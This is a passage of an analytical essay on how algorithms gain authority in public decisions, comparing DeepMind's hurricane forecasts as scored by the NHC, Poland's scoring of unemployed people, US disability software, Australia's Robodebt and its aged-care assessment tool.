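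The storm archive matters because global weather data are a poor guide to a hurricane's strength. Large air currents steer a storm, but its winds depend on processes near its core. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, notes that direct observations are sparse over the open ocean, where much of a storm's development happens. In the *TCBench* (2026) tests on 2023 storms, AI models forecast tracks skilfully but needed task-specific training or a later correction to give realistic wind speeds. DeepMind's model had such training. Its 28-kilometre grid is much coarser than those of the specialised hurricane models, and its developers can't fully explain why it predicts intensity so well.

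### How the NHC scores a forecast

After each season, NHC specialists reconstruct where every storm went and how strong it was. The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre, and the intensity error is the difference between the predicted and actual maximum wind speeds. Because some storms are easier to forecast than others, the NHC also calculates skill, which compares the error with that of a simple baseline:

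skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error.

The baseline for track forecasts is a model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives average errors for 103 three-day forecasts in the Atlantic. The baseline missed by 293.5 nautical miles, the official forecast by 81.4 and DeepMind's model by 66.5. (A nautical mile is about 1.15 miles or 1.85 kilometres.) The official forecast therefore had a skill of 72%, meaning that its average error was 72% smaller than the baseline's, and DeepMind's model had a skill of 77%.

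DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's, but its skill was only five percentage points higher. The gap looks smaller in skill because skill is measured against a baseline that both forecasts beat by a wide margin. This may be why Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the NHC.

The comparison is fair in two other respects. The NHC scores every model on the same set of forecasts, so no model scores better because it lacks a forecast for a difficult storm. It also focuses on guidance available before the official forecast goes out, three hours after the forecasting cycle begins. Some models take longer than that to run, so the NHC adjusts their previous run to match the storm's current position.

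### Results for 2025 and 2026

The table gives average errors from the same NHC report, in nautical miles for track and knots for intensity.

| 2025 season | NHC, 1 day | DeepMind, 1 day | NHC, 3 days | DeepMind, 3 days | NHC, 5 days | DeepMind, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track | 31.1 | 26.4 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 168.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track | 27.3 | 27.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 111.9 | 87.3 |
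| Atlantic intensity | 9.3 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity | 7.9 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's model beat the official forecast on track in most comparisons, but the official forecast was as good or better on intensity. The five-day figures use only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts. Many of these were made six hours apart for the same storm, so there are far fewer independent tests. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic and first five Pacific storms because DeepMind's forecasts weren't available yet.

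Forecasters did best at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Mistakes here are especially dangerous because such a rapid change can leave people on the coast too little time to evacuate. According to the *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025), official forecasts caught more of these episodes in the Atlantic in 2025 than any model did. They also did better on a score that penalises false alarms as well as misses.

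The available figures for 2026 come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, and run to 6 September. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the NHC's, but a blend of models called HCCA did better than both.

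Franklin's figures combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. The Atlantic's only hurricane of the year was Isaias, in October, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the figures contain no Atlantic hurricanes. They probably depend mostly on the Pacific, where DeepMind already had its largest lead at long range in 2025. They are good evidence of a second strong season, but weaker evidence that the model has overcome its five-day weakness in the Atlantic.

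The people who scored the model were not entirely independent of it, since Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez co-authored DeepMind's August 2026 paper on it in *Nature*. Chalumeau and Renard (2026) provide an outside check from France in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* They scored ranges of possible positions instead of single tracks, and found that DeepMind's model beat the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based system for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated. They also found that DeepMind's model still had problems with intensity and with how well the spread of its forecasts reflects uncertainty.

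### Why accuracy could earn trust quickly

Hurricane forecasters make a new prediction every six hours and learn within five days whether it was right. The NHC issued 240 forecasts in the Atlantic and 298 in the eastern Pacific in 2025, so users of a new model could see it succeed and fail many times in one season. Forecasts don't change a hurricane's path, so forecasters can compare what they predicted with what happened, whereas a judge who jails a defendant never finds out what that person would have done if released.

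The results are also hard to hide, because anyone can see where a storm lands. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that in October 2026, conventional models first had Hurricane Isaias heading towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. One storm is too little to judge a model by, as Hogsett warns.

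Forecasters, developers and the public also all want to know where the storm will go. An elected judge may have reasons to reject an accurate score, but a forecaster gains nothing from getting a hurricane's track wrong. Forecasters had also combined imperfect models for decades before AI arrived. People in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but an NHC forecaster sees every model make mistakes and can ask which makes the smallest. Forecasters could adopt one more model without giving up their own role.

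Forecasters did not need to understand the model fully either. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that not knowing why the model gets the right answer makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable". In *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025), Hogsett says that forecasters are growing used to trusting AI output even though they understand these models less well than traditional ones.

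The European Centre's AI model is a useful comparison because the same forecasters have access to it and to DeepMind's. In 2025 it forecast tracks about as well as DeepMind's model but had essentially negative skill on intensity, meaning that it did worse than a simple baseline. Lowry therefore praises its tracks but recommends caution about its intensity forecasts. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a correction that Lowry says cut the model's intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. If the correction proves itself and forecasters then start to use the model's intensity forecasts, with no change in the NHC's rules, that would be strong evidence for the capability view.

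Trust based on past performance can still mislead in a particular case. Before a blizzard hit New York in February 2026, the American Global Forecast System, a physics-based model, consistently predicted a major snowstorm, while newer AI models were less certain. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026) reports that many forecasters waited, partly because the older model had a poor reputation and no other model agreed with it. Judging a model by its record is usually sensible, but this time the forecast was right.

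### What governance contributed

DeepMind's accuracy depends on public institutions. Governments paid for much of the observing network behind the reanalyses, and Brown notes that developers trained the AI models on a baseline built with physics-based models. Each new forecast depends on public institutions too. Hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross told ArcaMax that DeepMind's and most other AI models take their starting conditions from the European Centre, which combines readings from satellites, weather balloons and aircraft that fly into storms. If governments stopped collecting these data or restricted access to them, the model's forecasts would probably get worse even if its code stayed the same.

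Public scoring also let people check accuracy. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2026) pages have published the accuracy of its forecasts and models since 2005, and anyone can download its official errors back to 1970. A private company that entered this system chose neither the test nor its competitors. Federal law also requires the NHC to track its performance against annual goals. In 2025 it aimed for an average two-day track error of 52 nautical miles in the Atlantic and narrowly missed, at 53.4. DeepMind's model averaged 41.4 on a slightly smaller set of forecasts, so managers had a reason to want it regardless of who built it.

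The NHC also controlled how it adopted the model. It helped DeepMind develop the model, tested it before using it in operations, and in 2026 added it to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models and which forecasters rely on heavily. The model's output can now affect an official forecast even if the forecaster never looks at it separately. Some of these blends, including HCCA, follow rules written by people that automatically give more weight to models that have been more accurate in the past.

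People still issue the official forecast, and they try to keep it steady, which the accuracy tables don't measure. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth between runs, but officials planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't reverse every six hours. Forecasters therefore adjust gradually, and Lowry writes that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones. Which forecast was better depends on how much a decision-maker values steadiness, and the NHC made that judgment, not the model's developers.

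The NHC also defends the standing of its own forecast in its public statements. Hogsett says in the Q&A that the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". The 2025 track results contradict his claim about skill. Official track forecasts did beat the best individual model over 2023–25 overall, but that comparison didn't include DeepMind's model. DeepMind directs readers to their national weather service for official warnings, so forecasting tracks more accurately hasn't given the company formal authority to issue them.

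### Reported reliance and measured reliance

Most of the evidence that forecasters rely on AI comes from their own statements. Freedman reports that NHC forecasters credited DeepMind's model with making them more confident that Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025, would strengthen rapidly. The NHC gave almost three days' notice that Melissa would strike as a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class. But Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that the NHC's intensity forecasts had lower errors than all the models up to four days ahead. The forecasters evidently added something of their own, and these results don't show what they would have predicted without DeepMind's model.

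The NHC's verification reports measure accuracy rather than the models' influence on forecasters, but they rule out complete deference. If forecasters had copied DeepMind's three-day Atlantic tracks in 2025, their average error would have been 66.5 nautical miles instead of 81.4. They may have departed from the model to keep their forecasts steady, because it was new, or because its output sometimes arrived late. The gap of up to 30% in 2026 suggests they were still departing from it after a year's experience. Brown says specialists check models against live aircraft and satellite data. To the extent that they do, they judge each output on its merits, so the model could have considerable influence but little algorithmic authority in the strict sense.

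To measure how much DeepMind's model influences official forecasts, the NHC could ask forecasters to draft a track before seeing the model's, then calculate the weight of advice from how far they move towards it. The NHC would also have to remove DeepMind's model from the blends that forecasters consult for the draft, or the draft would already contain its advice. Comparing official forecasts with DeepMind's wouldn't settle the question, because two good forecasts of the same storm will be close together anyway.

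## Scoring the unemployed in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software that scored unemployed people and sorted them into three groups, called profiles. The law offered each profile different help. Staff could change a profile they disagreed with, so formally the software only gave advice. Yet they accepted nearly all of its results, even though they had no check on it such as hurricane forecasters have, who learn within days how far each model missed.

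Registering at a job centre gave people free health insurance, but fewer than 17% of those registered received unemployment benefit. Programmes such as training courses and subsidised jobs were also scarce, reaching fewer than 13% of registered people in 2011. Job centres complained that some people registered only for the insurance, and this suspicion influenced the scoring.

### From 24 answers to a profile

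*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reconstructs the scoring from leaked papers and from documents that a campaign group won in court. The software used 24 pieces of data. Eight came from the job centre's records: age, sex, education, work experience, foreign languages, disability, time out of work and past failures to cooperate. A counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview, choosing from lists of answers that the unemployed person couldn't see. Each answer earned 0 to 8 points, and being a woman added one point. A higher total supposedly meant that the person was less employable.

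Suppose a woman of 52 has only a lower-secondary education, has been out of work for over two years and lives in a remote village. Her age adds 5 points, her education 8, her time out of work 6, the village 5 and her sex 1, for a total of 25. In the interview she says that the job centre should find her work (7), that she can't tell when she could start (8) and that she isn't ready to do anything more to improve her chances (8). She hasn't prepared a CV in the past month (4), registered mainly for health insurance (4) and wouldn't have registered if she had insurance from another source (4). If every other answer scores zero, she has 60 points, which puts her in profile III.

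The shares in the table come from official statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

| Profile | Points | Share of the unemployed | Help available | Duty to look for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 22 | 2% to 5% | Mainly job offers, with training or a business subsidy in justified cases | Yes |
| II | 23 to 59 | About two-thirds | The full range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs, if funds allowed | Yes |
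| III | 60 or more | About 30% | Optional or outsourced schemes, which few offices offered | No |

This description of the sum is slightly simplified. The software kept separate subtotals for a person's "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work, and multiplied them by coefficients before applying the cut-offs (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*).

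Profile III suited people who wanted only the insurance, because they kept it without looking for work. But someone with a disability who wanted a job could get almost none of the job centre's help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that 300,000 to 400,000 people a year were in this profile. Anyone who refused profiling lost their unemployed status.

### Why counsellors accepted the results

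In the first six months, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. About half of the counsellors never changed one, and in 32% of offices nobody did, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska's *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?", 2021). They write that the system worked almost like automated decision-making in those months. Corrections probably became more common later, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur still put them below 4%.

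To override the software, a counsellor had to type a justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe an on-screen warning that the system registered every change, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. AlgorithmWatch reports that counsellors mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

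The workload figures support the first explanation. In 2014 the job centres had one counsellor for every 234 unemployed people. The average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December of that year. In 2015 most took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions. Kentucky's judges overrode their risk tool far more often, but they needed only a word or two to do it and had no supervisor to satisfy.

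Accepting a result could also save work later. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she didn't have to take care of people in profile III, which gave her time for those she could help. In her office, these people might come in only twice a year, while people in profile II came as often as once a week. Moving someone from III to II therefore added appointments as well as paperwork.

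Counsellors did not have to trust the software to follow it. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override its results. Automation bias may have contributed to this reluctance, but Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research on human oversight has concentrated on such mental limitations and neglected the conditions in which staff work.

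The 44% figure doesn't mean that counsellors knowingly accepted wrong results in nearly half of cases, because a counsellor could think profiling useless without thinking a particular profile wrong. If an office had no programmes for people in profile III, for example, even a perfect diagnosis would not have enabled it to help them.

In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one counsellor in each of 190 randomly chosen offices what they did when a result seemed wrong. 58% said they always or usually corrected it, 9% did so about half the time, and 33% usually or always let it stand. If most counsellors did correct results they thought were wrong, they must have thought few were, because the correction rate was below 4%. They may also have exaggerated their independence, or changed the answers entered into the software before it calculated a profile.

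### Changing the answers instead

Counsellors had many chances to influence the answers. In the same survey, 61% said at least half of their interviews involved situations that the answer lists didn't cover. The list of obstacles to finding work, for example, had no entry for homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was having no address, and a lack of "job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was personal hygiene. Another approach was to put the person in profile III whatever the score.

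In the invented example, a counsellor could record that the woman registered mainly for help finding work rather than for insurance. That answer scores 0 instead of 4, so her total falls to 56 and she moves to profile II. The computer would record no override, although the counsellor had decided the outcome. No one knows how often this happened. Counsellors couldn't do it reliably while the ministry kept the points secret, and a four-minute interview left little time to try.

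Practice also varied between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer's result was final, while in others it was one part of a broader diagnosis, and in some cases staff adjusted profiles to meet the unemployed person's expectations. Since all these offices had the same software and the same law, the differences must have come from something local, such as managers, caseloads or habits. The national override rate doesn't show this variation.

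### Acceptance as evidence of accuracy

Employment services elsewhere mostly use models that estimate a person's chance of staying out of work for a long time. Officials can test such a model by waiting to see who finds a job. The Polish ministry instead chose a psychometric model, the kind psychologists use to measure traits they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. It was supposed to measure "employment potential".

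Such a model assumes that the hidden trait causes the answers, just as mathematical ability affects how many sums a pupil gets right. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues point out that this makes no sense for much of the Polish questionnaire, because a person's distance from the labour market doesn't determine her age or where she lives. For statistical support, the ministry relied mainly on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far answers to a set of questions rise and fall together. The ministry accepted values above 0.6, although 0.7 is the usual minimum. Even a high value wouldn't have shown that the questionnaire measured distance from the labour market, because answers can also rise and fall together when the questions measure something else.

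The ministry never tested whether the profiles measured what it said they did. In its documents, it argued that the tool worked because job-centre staff had not opposed the results en masse, and it proposed treating corrections as a sign of errors. It acknowledged in the same documents that staff avoided making corrections. In effect, the ministry discouraged corrections and then counted their absence as evidence of accuracy. It later added a list of standard justifications to make corrections easier.

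The profiles may still have been roughly right for many people, since education and time out of work probably help predict who will find a job. But counsellors had no record of successful predictions to go by, so that can't be why they deferred. Poland is therefore a better example of an algorithm having authority without demonstrated capability than of one having authority despite known failure.

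### What the law left open

The statute provided only that a person's profile should offer help suited to their needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors for job centres to consider, such as "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements", but gave them no weights. On their own, these texts called for an official to judge each case as a whole, and a Polish court later interpreted them that way. The software replaced that judgment with fixed points and cut-offs.

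Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the questionnaire with the law and found differences that translation into code can't explain. One question was about what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. One possible answer was taking a job without a contract. Under the ministry's handbook, this was a sign of a good attitude, although the Labour Code requires a written contract. Other answers that counted as willingness, such as moving abroad, went beyond what the law required of unemployed people.

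A person's profile depended partly on how many people the ministry wanted in each group, which took the cut-offs further from the idea of individual need. An internal report set out a target of 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, and the ministry adjusted the formula on pilot data to produce those shares. In 2015 it changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15% without telling parliament or the public. It expected the change to affect how more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people, were classified. The official shares that AlgorithmWatch cites missed both targets by a wide margin, so the ministry's control over the results was far from complete.

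The order of events also makes it hard to see the software as a translation of the law. Its designers had a first version with points by the end of January 2013, six months before the ministry published the draft statute. The ministry published the draft regulation listing the factors on 30 December, after the team had finished the questionnaire. One member told the researchers that the team had worked "a bit in the dark" because the outline of the law was secret.

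In Poland, the ministry kept most of the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis expected to pass to the people who turn statutes into software. Its officials designed the questionnaire with managers and counsellors from eight job centres, and they settled even the points for each answer through discussion. A statistician joined later, mainly to refine the questionnaire and make the formula produce the planned shares. This account rests partly on 12 interviews with people who may have wanted to spread the responsibility, but the ministry's documents and the dates support it.

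### The case for a common standard

Before 2014 the law gave priority to groups such as the long-term unemployed, but these groups made up about 90% of everyone registered, so in practice counsellors chose who got a place. Offices chose differently, and critics accused them of favouring people who were likely to find work anyway. The ministry couldn't order the offices to change, because they had answered to local governments since 2000, but it could write the software they all used.

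It argued that asking everyone the same questions would mean that similar people were treated alike throughout the country and that public money went to those it could help most. In a 2015 report, it said the algorithm had greatly reduced variation in how staff made decisions. Uniform criteria are valuable when there isn't enough help for everyone, because an applicant's chances shouldn't depend on which town she lives in or which counsellor she meets.

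The way counsellors used the questionnaire weakened this case. In the 2019 survey, 82% said they reworded questions in at least half of their interviews, so two people with the same circumstances could still get different scores. The software also didn't remove the incentive to favour people who were likely to succeed, because job centres received extra money for high employment rates. One manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that he urged staff to train motivated people in profile I under the exception for justified cases, because they were most likely to succeed.

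The ministry kept the questionnaire secret because it feared that people would give the answers that earned the best profile. The fear was reasonable, since AlgorithmWatch confirms that some people did so after the questionnaire was published. But secrecy also prevented a public argument about the choices in the formula. Some members of the design team thought the law linking health insurance to registration was bad. The ministry had tried to change it but couldn't get the finance ministry's approval, and the team saw the algorithm as a way around the problem.

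### Closing off a line of reasoning in American disability claims

Software can also narrow what officials may consider without giving them a score. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes eCAT, a program that American disability examiners must use when they first decide a claim. It leads them through the five steps the regulations require and produces the written explanation judges read if the claimant appeals.

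With version 9.0 of its eCAT software, the Social Security Administration stopped examiners from using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision, without changing the regulation. A Polish counsellor could choose another profile and write down why, but an American examiner can't enter reasoning that eCAT has no path for. A judge who later reads the explanation sees no sign that any reasoning is missing.

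Talbert is arguing for more public scrutiny of such changes, and he doesn't show how many claims this one affected. The agency said it wanted to stop examiners from using the rule inadvertently, so it may have been preventing mistakes. He gives a stronger example from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which changed its risk assessment software so that it could no longer recommend release. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

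### How the Polish system ended

The data protection authority objected while parliament was still considering the law, and the Commissioner for Human Rights (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2016) raised concerns in December 2014 and again in March 2015. In summer 2015 the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the ministry for the algorithm under freedom of information law. The ministry refused, but in April 2016 a court ruled that the algorithm was public information, and Panoptykon published the questions and points.

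The Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, also examined the system. According to AlgorithmWatch, it found that profiling was ineffective and could cause discrimination. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III, where they had little chance of help.

In December 2016 the Commissioner challenged the law before the Constitutional Tribunal. The full judgment, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), sets out each side's position. The minister argued that job centres already held most of the data and that profiling made public spending more effective. Parliament's representative considered profiling necessary but agreed with the Commissioner that the statute gave the minister too much freedom over people's personal data. The Prosecutor General reached a similar conclusion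 about the minister's powers.

According to the Constitutional Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), its unanimous ruling of 6 June 2018 struck down only the provision that let the minister determine by regulation how job centres assigned profiles. The constitution requires parliament to set the rules for collecting such personal data by statute. The Tribunal rejected the Commissioner's other main complaint, holding that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile, and discontinued the rest of the case.

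The Tribunal therefore didn't rule that the scores were inaccurate or discriminatory, that the state may not profile unemployed people, or that a person must make the decision. It left the provision in force for another 12 months, which gave parliament time to write the list of data into the statute. Once the list was in the statute, job centres could in principle have kept using similar questions and points.

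The government abolished profiling by December 2019 instead of legislating to keep it. A different government had introduced the system, and by then auditors had criticised it and job centres had complained, so the ruling doesn't fully explain the decision. But after the ruling, profiling could not continue unless parliament acted. An accurate tool with the same legal defect would also have lost in court, but evidence that it worked would have given the government more reason to seek a new statute.

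## Australian benefits and aged care: from Robodebt to an algorithm assessors cannot overrule

Polish clerks could override their software but rarely did. Two Australian systems gave people less power to resist. Between 2015 and 2019, a scheme known as Robodebt calculated that hundreds of thousands of people owed money to the welfare system, and it continued after lawyers and a tribunal member had questioned whether its method was lawful. Since November 2025, another system has determined how much help older people get at home, and the professionals who assess them are not allowed to change the result.

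### Averaging a year's wages

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone with no wages in a fortnight can receive the full benefit for it, even if she earned well earlier in the year. People therefore reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services every fortnight. The tax office had a less detailed record from employers, often just the total they had paid someone over the year. Robodebt compared the two records and, where they didn't match, could spread the annual total evenly across the fortnights.

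Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She goes on benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. The software calculates

13 × A$2,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

The software treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. In a simplified version of the benefit rules, the full payment is A$550 and falls by 60 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce her payment by 0.6 × A$900, or A$540, so the software counts A$540 as an overpayment in each of those 13 fortnights. It calculates a total debt of A$7,020, although she owes nothing.

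The software has the correct figure for her annual income but wrongly treats it as spread evenly across the year. People who move on and off benefits are among the least likely to earn the same amount every fortnight.

### Making people disprove the debt

The faulty averaging would have done less harm if an official had needed to check each result before the department demanded money. Officials had used averages before, but they often asked employers for payroll records when the figures didn't match. Under Robodebt, the department asked benefit recipients to explain the difference, sometimes years after the job had ended. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, the department treated the average as their income and demanded repayment. It went from investigating roughly 20,000 mismatches a year to sending about that many letters a week by late 2016.

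Suppose the department writes to 100 people, 30 of whom owe money. If 40 of the other 70 find their old payslips, the remaining 30 get false debts, and half of all the debts are wrong. If only 20 find their payslips, 50 of the 80 debts are false. The same formula has a different error rate depending on how well people keep records and how long they have to search. The department could have reduced false debts without improving the formula, by asking employers for the records itself.

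The department had no legal right to shift the burden in this way. In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that an averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. When the court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, it found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

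### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on 7 July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation. The 2015 proposal to ministers omitted this warning and indicated that the scheme needed no new law. The government included the scheme in that year's budget, in a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion.

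The Royal Commission also described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the missing legal basis, as quoted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It criticised the bodies that should have stopped the scheme, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Terry Carney, a member of that tribunal, had ruled in March 2017 that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, and because the tribunal didn't publish such rulings, other people with debts couldn't cite them. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

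Robodebt's authority is hard to explain by capability. Officials had reasons to doubt the calculation from the start, yet for about four years it determined what people had to pay. Its authority came from a savings target and from a procedure that treated the calculated debt as correct unless someone disproved it. Complaints about wrong debts led to changes in the letters and the website, but the government stopped relying on income averages alone only when it was about to lose in court.

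Software can also keep applying a rule after parliament has changed it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines a system that cancelled jobseekers' payments. A change in the law gave officials discretion over cancellations, but the employment department, which had developed the change, didn't update its own policies and processes to match. The system automatically cancelled 45 people's payments under one provision before the department paused such cancellations in September 2024. It had no formal authority to cancel a payment without an official considering the case.

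### From an interview to a funding level

Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with washing. It has eight main funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) determines which level an older person gets. An assessor, often a nurse or another health professional, interviews the applicant about her physical abilities, memory, mood and circumstances, and enters the answers into the tool. The IAT includes 11 separately validated tests, and the assessor gives those relevant to the applicant's situation.

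Two algorithms then process the answers. One classifies the applicant and the other assigns a priority, which affects how long she waits for funding. Departmental papers released under freedom of information law, Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), describe three layers in the classification:

1. The applicant's functional abilities, such as whether she can walk or dress without help.
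2. How well she is already managing with the help she has. Two people who can't cook may need different amounts of support if only one lives with a daughter who does.
3. "Compounding factors" that make her case more complicated than those of other people with similar abilities and help.

The result is a Support at Home level, a place in a separate programme for people with simpler needs, or a finding that the applicant isn't eligible for ongoing help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers. The third uses regression equations, which are weighted sums like Sarbin's formula for students' grades. The Rules don't contain those equations, so an applicant can't fully reconstruct her level from the Rules.

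In Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the health policy researcher Hal Swerissen explains how the support levels were set. He writes that the best method would be to assess many people, record the care they receive and check whether it leads to good outcomes. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support someone with a given set of answers would need.

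A formula based on experts' estimates can work well. Goldberg's equations outperformed the clinicians whose judgments they copied, but Goldberg could check the equations against actual diagnoses. If the Australian experts underestimated the needs of people with dementia, for example, a formula built on their estimates would consistently repeat the mistake, and comparing the formula with those estimates wouldn't reveal it.

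Swerissen also argues that errors in the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. If each test were right 95% of the time and all 11 had to be right to produce the correct level, the level would be right in 57% of cases (0.95 to the power of 11). The real effect is probably smaller, since assessors don't use every test with every applicant and some errors cancel out. His more important point is that nobody can say how large the combined error is without data on outcomes.

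### How the power to override disappeared

In 2021 a separate Royal Commission, on aged care, recommended a single assessment process, and the government then replaced its older assessments. The department tested the new questions for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system.

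Taylor Fry's reviewers, whose report is among the released papers, assumed a more cautious plan than the one the government adopted. They expected the department to test the model substantially, then use the results to decide how far a person would keep the final say. They called it prudent to run such a system for a time without letting it affect funding. They assessed the data mainly for use in a system that would work alongside human funding decisions, and excluded from their scope whether the system could perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

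*What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that the decision to remove assessors' power to override the algorithm was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, a fact that emerged at a Senate hearing on 1 April 2026. The government presented that budget in May 2024. Taylor Fry had understood that the department would start using the classification that July, for older home-care programmes. The decision therefore came before the tool had a year of routine use, and about 18 months before it allocated any Support at Home money. The timing suggests that the government chose a binding formula while working out what the programme would cost, but doesn't prove that it did so to save money.

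The Aged Care Act lets officials called assessment delegates decide an applicant's level, but only by the methods in the Rules. On 31 October 2025, the day before the Act took effect, the department prepared talking points for staff calling the organisations that employ assessors. Anyone recommending ongoing home support had to accept the tool's result. The staff were to say that the relevant section of the Rules did not allow a different level. The department made no exception for First Nations applicants, though it suggested assessors use culturally appropriate tests with them.

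The software still had an override button, which assessors needed when recommending residential care or short-term help, such as care at the end of life. It prompted them for a reason, as the Polish software had done. An assessor who used it to move someone from level 3 to level 4 would break the department's instructions, and the department planned to monitor overrides and address improper ones through its contracts. Those contracts were worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. The barrier was legal and contractual, so the government could remove it without rebuilding the algorithm.

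Assessors still control the answers they enter in the tool. In response to the complaint that it was removing clinical judgment, the department said assessors use that judgment when they complete the tool. A nurse who thinks a level is too low can check whether she recorded the applicant's falls correctly, and a delegate can request a correction within 42 days. But if every answer is accurate and the level still seems wrong, she can't legitimately change anything. At the April hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they couldn't override the result.

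### What people's requests for review show

An applicant who disagrees with her level has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department for a review. Swerissen writes that about 800 people had done so by April 2026, which was about 1% of applicants if assessments continued at the previous year's pace of roughly 200,000 a year. Like a low override rate, a low rate of review requests is weak evidence that the tool is accurate, because applicants often didn't know how it had reached their level and may have been too ill or tired to argue.

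By around June 2026, Liao reported the following results for 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

The department changed the original decision in 132 of the 224 reviews it decided on the merits (59%). People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, so the rate can't be assumed to hold for all assessments. It also doesn't show that the formula was at fault. If reviewers must follow the same Rules as delegates, they would mostly be correcting an answer or adding information the assessor had missed. The figures don't show how often the formula gave the wrong level when every answer was right, which is the situation an override is meant for.

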